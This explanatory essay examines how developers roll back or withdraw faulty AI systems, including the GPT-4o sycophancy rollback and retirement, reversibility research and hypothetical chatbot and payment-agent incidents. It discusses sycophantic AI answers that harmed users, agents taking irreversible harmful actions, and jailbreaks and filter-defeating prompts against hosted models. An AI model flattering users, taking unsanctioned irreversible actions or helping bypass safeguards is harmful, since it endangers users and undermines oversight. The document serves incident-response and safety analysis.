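The comparison between geoblocks and travel limits during an epidemic fails in several ways. Travel limits reduce contact between regions, whereas a geoblock stops use inside one region and usually lets messages cross. A prompt can reach every country as soon as someone posts it, without needing a traveller to carry it as a virus does. People can also recover from a virus and become immune, but a chatbot that follows a harmful instruction will probably keep following it until someone changes the chatbot.

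The most important difference is that the developer of a hosted model can change the version that answers requests in every country at once, whereas no health authority could alter the virus in every patient. Instead of only blocking the system in Ireland, the developer could correct the fault there and in New Zealand on the same day, before a chain in either country had time to restart the other.

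## What does a rollback leave in place?

Even when a developer corrects a hosted model in every country on the same day, the correction applies only to future answers. If Kestrel's company restores last week's model on Wednesday, a patient in Cork may already have followed the faulty model's advice and missed two days of tablets. That advice is still in her chat history, and any agent that ran on the faulty model may have changed records or moved money in systems the company doesn't control.

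*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, distinguishes an agent's internal state (its context and the information it has gathered) from the parts of the world its actions have changed. A developer can restore the internal state from a saved copy, but whether anyone can undo the changes to the world depends on what the agent did.

### Answers that people have already used

If someone quit their job in April 2025 because the flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged them to, they would still have been unemployed after the rollback. Programmers who used Claude during its faults in 2025 also still had the code it wrote for them, including any errors in it, after the model was repaired.

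To limit this kind of damage, a company has to find the people affected. Kestrel's company could search its logs for answers about stopping medicine and write to the users who received them. It could not reach people who had used Kestrel without an account or heard the advice second-hand. If a clinic had copied an answer into a printed leaflet, patients could keep reading it for months. Somebody would have to find and remove each copy, as with the Grok images that stayed on X.

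### Conversations, memory and tools

Text from the faulty version can also affect the restored one. A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages in a conversation along with each new question. If the patient reopens Tuesday's chat on Thursday, the restored model receives a transcript in which it appears to have told her to stop taking her tablets. It may correct that advice or build on it.

Many chatbots also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. The April 2025 update changed when GPT-4o saved such notes, according to OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI found that this memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account of the rollback covers the model and the system prompt but does not mention the notes that ChatGPT saved while the faulty version was running.

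As with the layers of a chatbot, an older model may not work properly with newer versions of an agent's other parts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists these parts as prompts, memory, tools, the software that coordinates the agent's work, and the rules that limit the agent.

Suppose an older model gives payment amounts in cents, and the company switched to a payment tool that expects euros when it introduced the new model. If the company restores the old model but keeps the new tool, an instruction to pay 50,000 cents becomes a payment of €50,000. To prevent such mistakes, the paper recommends a recovery package containing the earlier configuration, the tool versions, the routing settings and any steps needed to convert stored data. If the update changed the agent's memory, the developer may also need a snapshot taken before the update.

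Restoring a snapshot can also erase useful information saved since it was taken. If a patient told Kestrel on Tuesday that she was allergic to penicillin, going back to Sunday's memory would erase that. The company could avoid this by labelling each note with the version that wrote it and then reviewing only the notes from the faulty version. The paper's recommendations are untested on a real agent, since its only experiment is a statistical simulation of how to decide which updates to accept.

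### What it takes to undo an agent's action

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use "rollback" differently, to mean voiding or undoing an agent's actions. They point out that banks can already void fraudulent transactions, social media companies can take down posts, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. They want similar arrangements for agents, including a standard way for users to request a reversal. Two users could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

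An action can be reversed exactly only if it meets three strict conditions set out in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026). Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that edits a private file can meet all three conditions if it saves a copy first. If it emails the file to a stranger, it fails the third condition, because deleting the email doesn't erase what the stranger has learned.

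Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. They classified 115 (21%) as having effects that nobody can undo, and most of the rest only read information. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 57% were irreversible. The labels are drafts, and the percentages don't account for how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI system's help, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 tools to a less reversible class, so the true share of irreversible tools may be higher.

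In a test where a colleague edited a file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's changes worked when the two had edited separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when their edits overlapped. A saved copy is therefore most useful immediately after a mistake, before other people have built on the changed file.

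Where an action cannot be reversed exactly, the agent may be able to offset it with a new one, such as a refund. Database engineers have planned for this since the 1980s with a method called a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies to agents. A saga breaks a long task into small steps and pairs each with an operation that can offset its effects. If the task fails, the system runs these operations for the completed steps. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system that does this in reverse order and another in which an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of executed actions. The order can matter. If an agent registered a supplier's bank account and then paid it, staff should recover the payment before they delete the account details they need to trace it.

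*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 research publications it covered offered any rollback mechanism. Commercial products may do better or worse.

### Two days of payments

Suppose a clinic in Cork has an agent that pays its suppliers and runs on the same rented model as Kestrel. The new version arrives on Monday. By the time the provider restores the old one on Wednesday, the agent has sent 400 payments of €500 each, of which 360 were correct and 40 were duplicates. The clinic has overpaid by €20,000, and restoring the old version does not recover the money.

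The clinic's staff first have to stop the agent and find the 40 duplicate payments. Reversing all 400 payments would leave suppliers unpaid for 360 genuine invoices. The remedy for each duplicate depends on where the money is. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Payments | Number | What the clinic can do | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | Leave them alone | None |
| Duplicates still waiting at the bank | 10 | Cancel them | None |
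| Duplicates that suppliers agree to return | 24 | Accept a refund or a credit on the next invoice | Delay and staff time |
| Duplicates that suppliers cannot or will not return | 6 | Claim on insurance or go to court | Up to €3,000 |

Only the ten cancellations come close to an exact reversal. The 24 refunds are compensation, and they depend on people who may take weeks to reply. If the clinic ran short of cash on Tuesday and paid its nurses late, the refunds will not undo that either.

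If the clinic restores the agent's memory from Sunday night along with the old model and instructions, the agent loses its record of the 360 correct payments. If those invoices are still in its inbox, it may pay them all again, which would cost €180,000, nine times the original error. *Always-On Agents* identifies this kind of failure, in which a restarted agent repeats an irreversible action. The clinic should therefore restore the old model and instructions but give the agent an up-to-date list of paid invoices from the bank's records. The survey also recommends linking every outside action to the record that justified it, so that staff who later find a bad record can trace the payments it caused.

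Easy refunds could make such errors more common. Chan and colleagues warn of moral hazard, because an agent's developer and users have less reason to prevent its mistakes if someone else bears the cost of reversing them. They suggest treating reversal like insurance, with a premium or a deductible. If the clinic had to pay the first €1,000 of any loss, for example, it would have more reason to require a person's approval for unusual payments.

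### Agents that repair the damage

An agent might also do some of the repair itself. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, then drew up eight criteria from the answers, including speed, the likelihood of success and the avoidance of new harm. A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans and tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring.

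The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a simulated desktop where an agent has already done some harm. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. One successful agent deleted the message, checked who still had access, sent the file to the right channel and told the people concerned. In a real office, these steps would not have undone the disclosure to anyone who had already read the spreadsheet.

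Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. One worked unaided. In the other two, a language model drafted ten recovery plans and a second model chose one. This second model followed the written criteria in one version and was trained on the 1,130 human judgments in the other. People compared the agents' complete attempts, and the results were converted to ratings on a scale like the one used for chess. The version with the trained selector scored 120 points above the unaided agent, which means people would prefer it about 67% of the time. The version with written criteria led by 75 points, or about 61% of the time.

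These are preferences between attempts, so they don't show how much of the harm any agent repaired. The agents also didn't have to notice that something had gone wrong, which was often the slowest step in dealing with the faults described earlier. When two people judged the same pair of repair plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that makes the repair most people prefer could still disappoint the person it has harmed, who may want a thorough repair more than a quick one.

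### Copies of the model itself

If a developer has published a model's weights, a rollback may not stop the faulty version from running. The developer can remove the files from its website and publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old files can keep using them and pass them on. Companies that host the model for others may agree to replace it, but someone who runs a copy on a private computer may never hear of the fault, or may prefer the faulty version because it refuses fewer requests.

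O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers of the most capable models to keep control of access and to take care when a partner company also holds the weights. Once a partner has its own copy, the developer needs the partner's cooperation to withdraw the model completely.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people to run on their own equipment. It can't take those models away from anyone who has downloaded them. By contrast, when it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT two days later, users who wanted to keep that model had no copy to run.

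### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because it had a successor, GPT-5, and did not present the withdrawal as a response to harm. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's release notes, which listed GPT-4o among several older models to be retired when GPT-5 launched. Existing conversations would continue with the closest GPT-5 equivalent. Ordinary users had no transition period, although developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

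Users protested at once. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

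On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving 15 days' notice. It said that newer models offered more of what GPT-4o's users had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is limited evidence of demand because only paying users could choose the model, and 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 would still be 700,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI has since given longer notice for some other models, with 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5.

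Developers also lost some of their access. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that on 17 February OpenAI removed from its API the version of GPT-4o that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so someone who had grown used to GPT-4o in 2025 could not get the same model back even by paying for developer access.

Some of the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o relied on it for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, found that about 13% described practical dependence, such as a business process built around the model. Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that users also valued relationships and habits they had formed over long use, which a more capable replacement did not automatically preserve. Both studies cover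 people who protested, so they show why some users objected but not how many users felt the same way.

The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) records eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry's AI-generated summary links the model's retirement to these lawsuits, but OpenAI's retirement notice does not mention them. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

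The protest is hard to interpret because the users who valued the model may overlap with those it harmed. A user's wish to keep GPT-4o could be evidence that it helped, or a symptom of the emotional reliance that OpenAI wanted to reduce. Asking users what they want can't settle this, for much the same reason that the April 2025 A/B test failed to reveal the flattery. But a sudden withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on a model. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who noted that someone who relies on ChatGPT for life advice could experience its removal without warning as a loss.

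OpenAI tried a narrower measure while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, it began routing some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Users could still use GPT-4o for other purposes, but the switch interrupted the conversations in which some of them valued the model most, and protesters added it to their grievances.

The restored model stayed in ChatGPT for about six months, and nobody has measured how much good or harm it did. The protest delayed its withdrawal even though OpenAI controlled every copy. In April 2025, by contrast, users had welcomed the removal of a days-old GPT-4o update because it gave them back a version they knew. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. A developer that finds a fault early therefore has fewer bad answers to trace, and probably fewer users who will protest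 the faulty version's removal.

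## When is a limited withdrawal better than a full one?

A developer that acts on a fault sooner has less to undo, but early in an incident the cause may still be unknown. The developer then has to choose between a limited withdrawal, which removes one feature or shuts out one group of users, and a full one, which removes the whole system for everyone. In six well-known cases, companies often limited what they withdrew, but none limited the withdrawal to one country.

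### Six withdrawals after public complaints

| Feature or system | Trigger | Time to withdrawal | What the company withdrew | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, 2016 | Offensive posts on Twitter | 16 hours | The whole chatbot | Offline "for the foreseeable future" |
| Galactica, Meta's science model, 2022 | Academics found invented references | 3 days | The public demo | Model files stayed available |
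| Apple's AI news summaries, January 2025 | False headlines; a complaint from the BBC | About a month after the complaint | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | Back later in 2025, as an option with a warning |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users complained of flattery | About 5 days, including the rollback | The update | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026 |
| Instagram references in Meta's Muse Image, July 2026 | Users and an actors' union objected | 3 days | That one feature | The rest of Muse Image stayed |
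| Image generation in Google Earth, July 2026 | Researchers and journalists warned of fake satellite pictures | 1 day | That one feature | Suspended while Google worked on safeguards |

Meta only partly withdrew Galactica. Vice reports that academics caught the model crediting real researchers with papers that did not exist. Meta took the demo down, but Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, note that anyone could still use the model's code.

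Apple's phones used AI to condense groups of notifications into one sentence. After BBC readers received a false summary that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself, Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that other apps kept them. The feature returned to news apps in iOS 26, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a setup screen where users could choose it, with a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning.

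*Introducing Muse Image* (2026) shows that Meta removed only the option to generate pictures by naming a public Instagram account and kept the image model. The Indian Express wrongly reported that the company had discontinued Muse Image. Meta withdrew the option everywhere, although it was able to limit features by country, since it had launched some of the model's other uses in only a few.

Google said it was "rolling back" the Google Earth feature, although it switched the feature off and did not restore an older version. *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (Horowitz, 2026) announced that the feature was open to web users worldwide from the first day.

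Outsiders seem to have raised the problem first in four of the six cases. Meta credited feedback for both of its reversals. Apple's statement gave no reason, but the BBC had complained a month earlier. Google said it had seen people sharing images that appeared to break its rules, and NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) names Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, as the first to write about the danger. It is less clear who raised the problem first in the other two cases. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to BBC's *Tay*, and some OpenAI staff had noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update before its release.

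The regional measures described earlier instead followed the jurisdiction of a regulator or a law. OpenAI blocked Italy and DeepSeek left South Korea's app stores because of national regulators, and X applied its geoblock on Grok where the images were illegal. The area covered by such a measure may not match the area affected by the fault.

Six famous cases can't show how companies usually behave. All six drew public complaints, so unsurprisingly, outsiders often noticed the problem first. A company that quietly switched off a feature in one country after its own staff found a fault might never appear in such a list. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, treats the Google and Meta reversals as part of a wider retreat, but this kind of news coverage favours quick and embarrassing failures.

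### What a withdrawal costs

The main argument for a limited withdrawal is that people unaffected by the fault can keep using the system. How much they would lose in a full withdrawal is hard to measure, and the largest published estimate needs careful interpretation.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines share prices during Italy's block on ChatGPT. Italian firms more exposed to generative AI, meaning those in industries likely to use it heavily, did about 9% worse than less exposed firms. A summary from Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu works, puts the gap between exposed Italian firms and comparable European stocks at 8.7%, and reports that small and new Italian firms did about 7% worse than larger, established ones.

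These figures are far too large to be the direct cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. If a firm's shares are worth fifteen years of its profits, losing a whole month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.6%. Investors did not know in early April that the block would end within the month, and they may have feared a long one. Other news may have affected the same industries. The fall in share prices is therefore evidence of investors' expectations but a poor measure of the block's cost.

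Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence in a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms, so that news about a firm would affect both groups. During the block, the Italians' reports contained less text that appeared to be AI-generated, and the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreigners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in programmers' overall output, but programmers still had other AI tools, so both results may be right. How much users lose when a system is withdrawn probably depends on what alternatives they have.

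Security professionals complained of a different harm when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within two days, more than 50 security leaders had signed an open letter saying that the US government's restrictions would limit their ability to find and fix software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at about 100. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the signatories, who included staff of Nvidia, Adobe and Google. They wanted the models back, so they had reason to stress the models' value. No one has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed during the nearly three weeks that Fable 5 was offline.

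O'Brien and colleagues expect shutdowns to do more harm as more businesses build on a model. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and in some industries people could die. Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use, which is one reason they want developers to have milder measures ready.

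### When a cheaper measure allows earlier action

A company should need less evidence for a measure that interrupts little useful service than for one that interrupts a lot. Suppose Kestrel now serves twenty countries with equal numbers of users, so 5% of its users are in Ireland. Irish patients report dangerous advice, but the company is not yet sure that the fault is real. The company values a day of service to all its users at 100 points. If the fault is real, the fault does 200 points of harm a day.

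A measure is worth taking if the probability that the fault is real exceeds the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. The table assumes nobody bypasses the block.

| Measure | Cost per day | Harm prevented per day if the fault is real | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Kestrel everywhere | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Block Ireland, where all the harm occurs | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
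| Block Ireland, with the harm spread evenly over all users | 5 | 10 | 50% |

If the harm is confined to Ireland, the company can justify a block there on much weaker evidence than a full withdrawal would require, so it can act sooner. If the harm is spread evenly, the block loses this advantage because it costs a twentieth as much as a full withdrawal but also prevents only a twentieth as much harm.

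### The dispute over proportion

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not single out foreign nationals in time. In a statement that day, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

The argument depends on a distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances, while a universal one opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It also doubted that any developer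 could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. If one were enough for a recall, it said, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models.

Anthropic planned to make any jailbreak either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. It did not claim that narrow jailbreaks were harmless. It had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it study and counter jailbreaks.

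The government cited national security as its reason. CyberScoop links the order to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards. According to later reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, so outsiders could not check whether officials knew of something worse than the demonstration Anthropic described.

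Anthropic's argument is stronger on the jailbreak than on foreign access. If rival models already give the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 because of this jailbreak would prevent little harm. But a foreign intelligence agency that gained access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, might not need a jailbreak. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping the models available.

The eventual remedy was a classifier aimed at the reported technique, which suggests that a limited measure could deal with the jailbreak. But Anthropic still had to train that classifier, so on 12 June it had no such measure ready to offer in place of a suspension.

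### When all users share the cause

The case for a full withdrawal is strongest when the fault is in something every user shares, such as the model's weights. Harm in one country is then an early sign of harm elsewhere. If Kestrel's company blocks Ireland for three days while it investigates, 95% of its users still have the faulty model. The average exposure across all users is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 days, compared with 3 days if the company had done nothing.

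In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, and its cars then entered closed construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The place where a fault is first reported is almost no evidence of whether its cause is local, though a company may assume that a fault is Irish because Irish users reported it first. A worldwide fault also has to be reported somewhere first, and with twenty equal countries, Ireland is as likely as any other.

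Later reports are more useful. If the fault were worldwide and all users were equally likely to report it, independently of one another, the chance of the next three reports all coming from Ireland would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But reports influence one another. Once a Dublin radio programme has covered the story, Irish patients know what to look for, while a patient in Wellington may take the same bad advice without suspecting anything.

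The company can test the New Zealand service before anyone there complains by asking it the Irish patients' questions. Suppose that one answer in 200 is dangerous in Ireland. If the New Zealand service had the same fault, there would be only about a 5% chance of getting 600 answers in a row without a dangerous one. The test could take less than an hour to run, but someone with medical knowledge would have to check the answers.

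A full withdrawal can also be necessary when a company can't be sure that its approved customers' accounts are secure. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on a second company's model. The second company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but the attackers might break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. It therefore removes access for everyone until it has repaired and tested its defences.

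### Four conditions

The arguments for limited and full withdrawal rest on different assumptions about the incident. Four conditions show which assumptions hold.

| Condition | When it favours a limited withdrawal | How the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cause lies | Only the affected group uses the faulty part | Put the same requests to the versions that other groups use |
| Whether the group can be identified | The servers can separate it from everyone else | Look for a reliable record of membership |
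| How much use leaks | Few people have a reason or an easy way to get round the measure | Compare use before and after, including use through VPNs |
| How much harm crosses regions | The harm stays with the person using the system | Find out where the victims and the users responsible live |

The location of the cause matters most. If the fault is present in every country, the other three conditions determine only how well a block protects the 5% of users in Ireland, and the remaining 95% still need another measure.

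A limited withdrawal can still make sense when a fault affects the whole system but does serious harm in only part of it. Apple's summaries could presumably misread a message from a friend as easily as a headline. But someone who gets a garbled summary of a message can open the original, whereas a false headline under the BBC's name may mislead many readers and damage the broadcaster's reputation. Apple could also identify the affected group exactly, because it only had to know which apps were news apps, not anything about their users.

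A regional measure did not suit the Google Earth feature because the harm could cross any border. Van Ess told NPR that he had asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and that it had refused nothing. Someone in any country could have made these pictures, so blocking the feature in the United States or Iran would not have protected either country from fakes. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) reports Google's reply that the images carried watermarks and did not appear to others in the main Google Earth view. But people were already sharing screenshots, and someone who sees one on social media may not check it for a watermark.

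The worldwide suspension removed a convenient tool, but people willing to take a few more steps could still make such fakes. NPR describes a false image of damage to a US base in Bahrain that someone appears to have made before the feature existed, by combining Google Earth pictures with Google's AI.

These examples may explain why none of the six companies chose a regional measure. A company can only estimate where its users are, but it knows exactly what each of its features includes. Users also can't use a VPN to regain a feature that the company has removed from its servers.

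### Two invented incidents

Suppose a leaflet in Kestrel's Irish database tells patients who miss a dose of a blood thinner to take a double dose the next day. The company's logs show that every dangerous answer drew on this leaflet. In a separate incident, a new image model that serves all twenty countries turns ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. The first complaint comes from a school in Galway.

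| Condition | Faulty leaflet | Fake nude pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cause local? | Yes, only the Irish service uses the database | No, all twenty countries use the same image model |
| Can the company identify the group? | Yes, its logs show which database supplied each answer | Only roughly, by inferring who is in Ireland |
| How much use would leak? | None, once the company has removed the leaflet | 46%, if users behaved like Pornhub's |
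| How much harm crosses regions? | Little, because patients mostly follow the advice themselves | 15.8%, if the pictures spread along the same lines as Facebook friendships |

A limited measure is better in the case of the leaflet. The company can remove the leaflet within minutes, or switch off health answers in Ireland until someone has checked the rest of the database. Shutting Kestrel down everywhere would take the service away from the other 95% of users without making any of them safer.

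An Irish geoblock would do much less about the fake pictures. The two percentages in the last column come from studies of other services and are only illustrative. Based on them, harm to people in Ireland would fall by 0.54 × 0.842, or about 45%. The number of fake pictures made worldwide would fall by 0.05 × 0.54, or 2.7%, and pupils in the other nineteen countries would have almost no protection.

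The company should therefore switch off the image tool in every country, but it has no reason to switch off Kestrel's written answers. This withdrawal would be full geographically but limited to one feature, much like Meta's removal of the Instagram feature from Muse Image.

### A short stop for everyone

On the first day, the company may not know whether a leaflet or the model is at fault. It could stop Kestrel's health answers everywhere for six hours, test the service in several countries, and then restore the answers in stages where it finds nothing wrong.

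Unlike blocking only Ireland, the stop deprives the other 95% of users of health answers for six hours, but it spares them dangerous advice during that time if the cause is shared. With the earlier values of 100 points for a day's service and 200 for a day's harm, extending the stop beyond Ireland is worthwhile only if a shared fault is more likely than not. If the harm were ten times as great, a chance above 5% would be enough. Briefly stopping the service everywhere therefore suits faults that could kill or permanently injure people better than faults that are merely annoying.

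The staged return also tests the diagnosis. If the company blames the leaflet, it can first restore health answers to 5% of users in New Zealand, check for dangerous answers, and then widen the group. It would restore them in Ireland last, after repairing the database. If dangerous answers appeared in New Zealand, the company would learn that it had been wrong about the cause, and only a few people would have had access.

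Short stops tend to grow longer, though. Apple called its news summaries "temporarily unavailable" in January 2025 and brought them back only with the next major version of its software. Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks, and finding the cause of an AI failure can take that long too. Before it stops the service, Kestrel's company should decide what test results it requires for the return and who can approve it. It also needs a plan in case the cause is still unknown when the six hours end, such as restoring Kestrel without health answers.

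Limiting how many prompts users can send is a milder way to gain time. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a developer raises its hourly prompt limit, and people then use the model's agents to destabilise a government and steal trade secrets. The developer lowers the limit again for everyone except essential customers such as emergency services, then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before lifting the restriction. This works when the harm depends on the volume of prompts. It would be little help against Kestrel's leaflet, because the bad advice could harm a patient who read it once.

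Exceptions for essential customers are also harder to justify when the answers themselves are dangerous. A clinic that relies on Kestrel at night may be unable to wait six hours, but if the company exempts it from the stop, its patients keep getting advice from a system that may be faulty. They would be safer if the clinic used an earlier version that the company had tested, or had a pharmacist on call.
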